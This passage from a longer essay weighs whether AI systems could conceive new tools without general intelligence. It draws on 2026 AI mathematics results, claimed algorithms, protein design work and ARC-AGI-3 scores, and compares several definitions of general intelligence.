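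Suppose an engineer asks a system for a way to draw circles of any size, and it returns a full description of a compass. The engineer has posed the problem and may test the answer, but neither counts as conceiving the invention. The system can't legally be the inventor, so the compass seems to have no inventor and shouldn't get a patent. This gives applicants a reason to play down what the system did. The patent office normally accepts the inventors that applicants name, so patent records probably won't show how often AI systems conceive inventions.

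### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest body of recent results is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

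OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 problems are about 9 per cent of those it tried, and the full solutions about 6 per cent. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per published result was nearly eleven times that estimate.

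It's less clear who thought of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the results would be some evidence for the open-ended version of the claim, in which the system also chooses the problem. But a model can easily produce thousands of questions, and it is harder to pick out those worth answering. OpenAI made the final selection.

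### A fixed list of Erdős problems

OpenAI had announced ten earlier results in August, from the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried, and called for a list of open problems, set in advance, with every failure counted.

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, published such a list a month later. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website about problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, looking for those that seemed most difficult and interesting (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection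 of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Bloom chose the problems, the model found the proofs and a program checked them. Nobody had published a proof for any of these problems by August, and the latest training cutoff that Epoch AI lists for the models it tested is June, so Astra couldn't have been repeating a published proof from memory.

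That precaution matters because of an earlier mistake. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. The search was useful, but the ideas came from other people.

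Bloom picked unusually hard problems, so Astra's score doesn't show how it would do on ordinary open ones. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. OpenAI used a different model and didn't follow Epoch AI's rules, so the two sets of results don't show how much better the newer model is.

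### What a Lean proof establishes

Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were published without full verification.

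Leech and colleagues put the share of results with Lean proofs at 42 per cent, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 per cent. By either count, most of the results have no Lean proof, so people have to find any mistakes in them.

Even a correct Lean proof needs to be checked against the manuscript that people will read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the manuscript. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

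The other is whether the formal statement expresses the problem people wanted solved. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists reviewed the proof at the company's request and accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem, but don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit objects that the official statement of the problem excludes "weak" existence proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory, and that OpenAI's proof is weak in this sense. Edward Witten, who helped write that statement, still calls the result a "very important milestone".

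Woit objects to what OpenAI says it proved, not to the logic of the proof. Similarly, a completely reliable evaluator may still approve a tool design for a slightly different job from the one somebody needed done.

### Where the mathematical ideas came from

Some of the results combine or extend known methods. One of the strongest is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. The result rules out zeros in a region where nobody had been able to before, and it has a Lean proof with a short, standard statement. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript introduces a new sieve, a kind of counting method, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*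 says that people edited the text for readability.

The Yang-Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Witten believes that with "ten Balabans" mathematicians would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of labour delayed the proof more than the lack of an idea did.

Another result looks more like a change of approach. It concerns whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula, but it relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech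 and colleagues wrote about the proof.

The best case for a new mathematical technique comes from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that within days people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that the work led to further results. Other people's use of a technique is better evidence that it is a tool than the developer's description of it.

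The source of the idea behind the Navier-Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Reading the proof can't settle the dispute, because a correct proof looks the same whoever had the idea. Prompts and full records of the model's work could help, but even for the October release, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

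### Proofs that people can't yet use

Mathematicians can't make much use of a new technique they don't understand. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, comes with a formal version in Lean. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly anyone understood any of the new proofs the day after their release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, complained that the manuscript mentioned earlier work without explaining its relevance.

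In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The May result shows that this doesn't have to happen. But if an unreadable proof settles a question, people have less reason to keep looking for the technique a clearer proof might have revealed.

People may also be the ones who notice what a result is good for. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a *New Scientist* report of 4 December, describes an OpenAI model's proof about the complexity of circuits. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, saw that the proof had a more important use in solving a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set the model.

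### New algorithms

Most of the 372 results settle whether a statement is true, but some are methods for calculating something, which makes them tools even in the ordinary sense. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists dozens of results in theoretical computer science, including several claimed algorithms. One is for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best guaranteed method has taken about 2^(n/2) steps since 1974, apart from small refinements, while the new one takes about 2^(0.49n).

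Beating a limit that has lasted half a century would be a notable mathematical achievement, but its practical value is much smaller. For 100 numbers, the number of steps falls from 2⁵⁰ to 2⁴⁹. This halves the running time if each step takes equally long, but any extra work per step could easily cancel the gain. For 1,000 numbers, the new method needs about a thousandth as many steps, but 2⁴⁹⁰ steps is still far more than any computer could perform.

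The collection also lists a matrix multiplication method in which doubling the width of large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 6.9 for AlphaEvolve's method. But previous methods with similarly low growth have been too cumbersome for any matrix people actually use. As with Subset Sum, a system could find a mathematically better algorithm that programmers wouldn't want to run.

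UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes a more surprising claim from 26 October, an algorithm from OpenAI that would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm can avoid an exponentially growing search when looking for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The company published a Lean proof and said that three computer scientists, including two who had helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, would check and explain the work. If the algorithm is correct, OpenAI's model conceived a tool that most experts believed couldn't exist.

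### Proteins and an enzyme system

Biological designs need laboratory tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports an August 2026 claim that Claude did better than human experts on some tasks. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. The results are Anthropic's own. Adaptyv Bio, whose laboratory tested the proteins, has also written about the work, but it sells such testing and so has an interest in the result.

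Adaptyv Bio describes combining a general model that plans the work, specialist models that predict and design protein structures, and an automated laboratory that makes and measures the proteins. If a specialist model supplies the shape of a binder, much of the idea comes from a system trained on proteins rather than on human writing. AI would still have conceived the tool, but this would be weaker evidence for premise 3, which is about language models.

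In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. "Helped" could describe almost any division of the work. The group had supplied much or all of the idea if its findings included an account of what the enzymes do, but Claude supplied an important part if it explained measurements that the group couldn't.

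The Copenhagen case and the Navier-Stokes dispute involve a kind of contamination that no training cutoff can prevent, because a user can give a deployed model unpublished ideas in conversation. To work out what the model contributed, an investigator needs the record of that conversation as well as the dates of the model's training data.

### AI research

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could come up with ideas for AI research, as part of building a test for something else. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the abstracts of 30 papers from a 2025 conference and had it write 100 research proposals for each. A second model compared the proposals with papers published before and after March 2026. Sonnet's training had ended in January, so it couldn't have read the later papers.

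Of the 3,000 proposals, 407 (about 14 per cent) contained at least one contribution that appeared in the later papers and none that the second model found in the earlier ones. This is better than the historical-cutoff models have done, but the test was easier. A proposal needed only one matching contribution, the second model compared it with only the eight most similar papers on each side of the date, and at least 50 later papers cited each original paper. Many of the matches may have been obvious next steps.

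The remaining problem is to find the good ideas among the 3,000. Liu and colleagues tested seven existing programs that check whether an idea is new. The programs that caught more disguised copies of published papers also rejected more of the ideas that researchers later took up. Liu's group built a program that did much better, catching 97 per cent of the copies and rejecting 1.5 per cent of the ideas later taken up. But such a program only estimates whether an idea is new, and most new ideas aren't worth pursuing.

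Two other 2026 studies went beyond proposals. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August, had models devise methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in AI systems and compared the models with 28 human researchers. According to its title, the models succeeded. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering but the original researchers rejected the results.

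The difference in outcome may be largely due to the tasks themselves. A researcher can measure whether a method reduces unwanted behaviour by counting how often the behaviour still occurs, so this task suits the tested-domain version of the claim. An open-ended research question has no such score, so an expert has to judge the answer. The July result comes from only two case studies, which makes it weak evidence about how often agents would fail.

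### From an idea to a finished product

More ideas or faster building may not lead to a similar increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes. If coding used to take up a share s of the work on a release, the number of releases rises by a factor of

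1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This is 1.3 when s is about 0.36. We'd therefore expect the gap if coding had been a little over a third of the work, and deciding what to build, testing and review took as long as before. The gap could also have other explanations, since the 180 per cent is the largest increase they found and some of the extra code may not have been useful.

Writing code is mostly building tools rather than conceiving them, but the gain from automating either is limited by its share of the total work. If having the idea is a tenth of the work of bringing a new pump to market, a system that produced the idea instantly would increase the number of new pumps by only about 11 per cent.

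Laboratory work has similar limits. The Next Web reports that Claude analysed measurements of a chemical sample in under 25 minutes. A chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour to do the analysis by hand, but the laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of the four days must have gone on something else, which a faster analysis wouldn't shorten.

In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A system may speed up early medical research, for example, but the drug still has to get through clinical trials, manufacture and regulatory approval. He also points to tacit knowledge. When Henry Ford began to mass-produce the Model T, delegations from several countries visited his factories because they couldn't learn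 from a blueprint how the workers organised production and solved problems each day.

Frey's point about clinical trials is compatible with the narrow form of the claim, because a system could take over conceiving drugs even if people still had to test and make them. His point about know-how is a stronger objection, because somebody who has never seen how a factory works may design a pump that the factory can't make.

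Turning an idea into a product is easier when one organisation already has everything else required. Google could use AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula because it already ran the data centres. An inventor with an equally good idea for a pump might still need a factory, a supplier of seals and a customer willing to try it.

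## Whether conceiving tools would amount to general intelligence

According to the claim about tools, a system could conceive them without general intelligence. Researchers define general intelligence in several ways, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

A hypothetical system, here called the designer, helps to compare the definitions. Its only job is to take a need that someone describes in words and describe a tool that would meet it and that a skilled person could build. It has no body, no goals of its own and no memory of earlier requests. A narrow designer can handle only pumps, while a wide one can handle any subject.

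### How the designer fares under five definitions

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count far more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 30-bit program about a billionth. Simulating a pump takes a program much longer than 30 bits, so a narrow designer would get almost no credit for its pumps if it failed at very simple games. A wide designer would have to act on its ideas as well as describe them, because the formula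 counts only results.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The formula also doesn't set a minimum score for general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report to which Legg and Hutter contributed, treats machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in an ideal agent called Universal AI. Somebody has to choose the point on that continuum at which intelligence counts as general.

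François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to design pumps equally well, one from a million simulated prototypes and the other from ten. The second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A search that needs thousands of proposals, as AlphaEvolve's usually does, could therefore find excellent tools without much intelligence.

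Other researchers judge general intelligence by the range of tasks that people can do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a generally intelligent AI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Even a system that could design many kinds of tools would fail this test if it lacked other adult abilities, such as remembering what happened last week. But most well-educated adults never conceive a new tool, so a system could probably pass without being able to conceive one.

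Krakauer points out that psychologists have long used "general intelligence" to mean something else. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers, and one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the share peaked at 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 per cent after developers began training models to reason at length. The 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, and some of the correlation arises because later models are better at everything. To apply this definition to tools, we'd have to compare many designers and see whether those that conceive good pumps also conceive good algorithms.

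The definition of general intelligence that suits the designer best comes from Smart and Clowes, in *Building AGI One Word at a Time*. They start from the philosophical view that human thinking sometimes extends beyond the brain into notebooks, diagrams and devices. They argue that an AI system could likewise become general by specialising in one task, building mechanisms that extend its own abilities. For example, language models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they read tokens instead of letters, but a model can write a three-line program to count them and use the result.

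The designer would qualify under this definition if it could use its own tools. If it only gave them to people, it would extend their abilities instead of its own. Smart and Clowes add that a model that knows a programming language well enough can in principle do anything a conventional computer can. But someone who knows the language well enough to write a letter counter in a minute may never think of a faster way to multiply matrices.

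### Prepared domains or any domain

If a system can conceive tools only in domains that its developers have prepared it for, it lacks general intelligence, but it also hasn't taken over invention as a whole. A system that can conceive them in any domain seems to need the general intelligence it was supposed to lack. For example, designing a surgical clamp requires some knowledge of anatomy, and designing a child's cup requires some idea of what toddlers do with cups.

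The dilemma is hardest to avoid with software. A program is a tool, and for any mental task a computer can do, some program does it. A system that could conceive a program for any purpose, and then run it, could do all of those tasks. It would be odd to deny that such a system was generally intelligent, at least in terms of what it could achieve.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest ARC-AGI test, places the models of early 2026 on the first side of the dilemma. It argues that they can automate a domain if they have enough background knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. It says human reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge in this way. That seems to overstate how general human reasoning is, since a pump engineer may be little use at designing a voting system. But its description of the models closely matches the tested-domain version of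 the claim, which also depends on feedback from an evaluator. Anyone who defends only that version can accept that the system isn't general.

A defender of the open-ended version, in which the system takes over conceiving tools in every domain, can reply that people write about every domain, including surgery and toddlers as well as pumps. A system that works only by predicting text could therefore still have a very wide scope.

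This reply succeeds only if "general intelligence" means thinking as people do, or includes abilities that a designer doesn't need, such as remembering what happened last week. Legg and Hutter's formula and the comparison with an adult both measure what a system can do, whatever its mechanism. By those standards, a text predictor that can do a wide enough range of tasks is general. Language also covers some domains much less fully than others. Plenty of text described the TEA laser, but the early accounts left out how short the wire had to be.

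Eric Drexler suggested an alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services, including services that create new services. To design a pump, an engineer might use one service to search patents, another to draft the parts and a third to simulate the flow. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* similarly argues that intelligence is social and depends on a division of labour among many agents. Companies already invent this way, without anyone in them needing to know everything.

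But the collection as a whole would still be general, as Drexler acknowledges in his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. A person or a service also has to notice when no existing service meets a new need, and specify one that would. If people do this, the system has taken over only part of conception. If a service can do it for any need, that service is a wide designer, and the same dilemma applies to it. Drexler's proposal is more useful as an argument against the assumption that a general system must be a single agent with its own goals.

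### A separate algorithm for general intelligence

The dilemma matters less if there's no sharp boundary between handling many domains and handling any domain. One argument for a sharp boundary is that people have a distinct general-intelligence algorithm. An animal learns what a new fruit is and whether it's good to eat at the same time, by trying it, whereas a person can listen to the rules of a new game and work out tactics before playing. According to this argument, the person must be able to form entirely new abstractions and to plan with any abstraction, however unfamiliar. Each ability would be of little use without the other, so a system would either have general intelligence or lack it.

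Critics answer that language and culture alone could explain the difference. Nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal that has no language, so its failure to plan from them doesn't show that it lacks a planning algorithm. The critics accept that general strategies such as trial and error exist, but they think most progress comes from the detailed knowledge people accumulate by using them.

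If the critics are right that general intelligence has no distinct algorithm, a system could keep adding domains until it covered most of what people need, without crossing a threshold. If there is such an algorithm, a system that lacked it would get stuck whenever a tool required a truly unfamiliar idea, however many domains it had mastered. Only experiments can settle this, and games that come without instructions are a natural place to start.

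### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the 135 small games that make up ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. People new to the games have solved all of them.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that a system completes, the score is

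(actions a person needed / actions the system needed)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 per cent. This puts Chollet's idea of efficient learning into practice, but it counts only actions in the game. It ignores the enormous amount of text and practice that a model has been through before it starts.

When the test launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, and an April revision of the paper raised that figure to 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory.

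The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The second, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard one.

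OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the 99.9 per cent is probably the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. A system that completed every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the person would score about 62.7 per cent, so that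 figure is not the share of levels Astra solved.

The added memory is a mechanism that extends the model, as Smart and Clowes describe, but OpenAI's engineers conceived it. Whether that undermines the higher score depends on what the engineers put into the memory. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general features that any customer can use, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built by hand. It scored 97.1 per cent on a game they knew and 0 on an unfamiliar one, because most of the understanding had come from them.

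Astra also made its own tools. In a separate setup where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This is some of the best evidence that a language-based system can conceive tools in a domain that nobody has described to it, though the programs were familiar kinds, such as planners and search algorithms. In another game, Astra kept track of the moving parts in an algebraic shorthand it invented. If invented notation counts as language, this supports the reply that language can be used in every domain, even one that contains no words.

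We don't know how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could have a model generate millions of puzzles similar to those in earlier ARC tests, solve them and learn from the solutions. It raises the suspicion that something like this happened, intentionally or not. The format of the new test has also been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When another puzzle combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the previous version of Opus. This evidence is about Opus 5, but the same doubt applies to Astra.

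Even so, Astra's scores make it harder to say that current systems work only in prepared domains. ARC Prize sees the scores as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals. Astra had to discover the goal of each game, but the designers had already chosen it. An inventor who decides that offices need a way to copy documents has to choose the goal as well.

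### Whether current models already qualify

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence, which they define as abilities across many subjects, and strong performance within them, at the level of individual people. Johnson, describing the article for the University of California, says they don't require a system to be perfect, have a body or work as a brain does. They set out three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert problem-solving and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In their view, models have reached the first two, and the third should not be required because few people reach it.

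If Chen and colleagues are right that current models already have general intelligence, we can't use those models to show that a system could conceive tools without it. Their claim would not undermine Premise 4, that conceiving tools need not reproduce human cognition.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply, also in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that good test results don't establish flexible and reliable competence. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs that contain people can do so with new photographs, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. The three also say that language models lack lasting goals and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes.

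This reply does little to weaken the claim about tools. The tested-domain version of that claim describes a system that needs a person to pose the problem and a test to catch its mistakes. Such a system could conceive tools and still fall short of general intelligence as Quattrociocchi and colleagues understand it. They are also sceptical of the Erdős proofs, which they say mainly recombine existing techniques. That may count against general intelligence, but it doesn't rule out inventing tools, since a drawing compass also recombines existing parts.

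Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, considers it circular to treat a language model's behaviour as evidence of thought, because engineers build these models to behave as though they think. But he accepts that for some tasks it's enough that the result works, since code either runs or doesn't. We can likewise judge a compass by whether it draws a circle, whatever went on in the system that conceived it. Vannacci's argument in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that human minds and language models aren't directly comparable is therefore less relevant here. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, apart from the statistical factor in test scores. Even if he's right, we can still ask which tools a system can conceive.

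Alison Gopnik also rejects the question, because she sees language models as a cultural technology, like print. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and three colleagues extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise more information than any one person has. A market can help people invent things, but nobody asks whether it is generally intelligent. The comparison works well for a model that only answers questions from what it has read, but it is less convincing for Astra in the maze game, where it had the kind of contact with its surroundings that Gopnik thinks innovation needs.

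Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He wants systems to learn how the physical world works from richer data, such as video. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The number of bytes may not matter much if Rothschild is right about how well text compresses information. LeCun's argument is still a good reason for caution about pumps and hinges, whose behaviour people often see and feel without describing, but it applies less to algorithms.

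Many researchers shared his doubts, at least until recently. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey predates all ARC-AGI-3 results. The question was also about general intelligence rather than tools, so someone could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AI systems to conceive most new algorithms.
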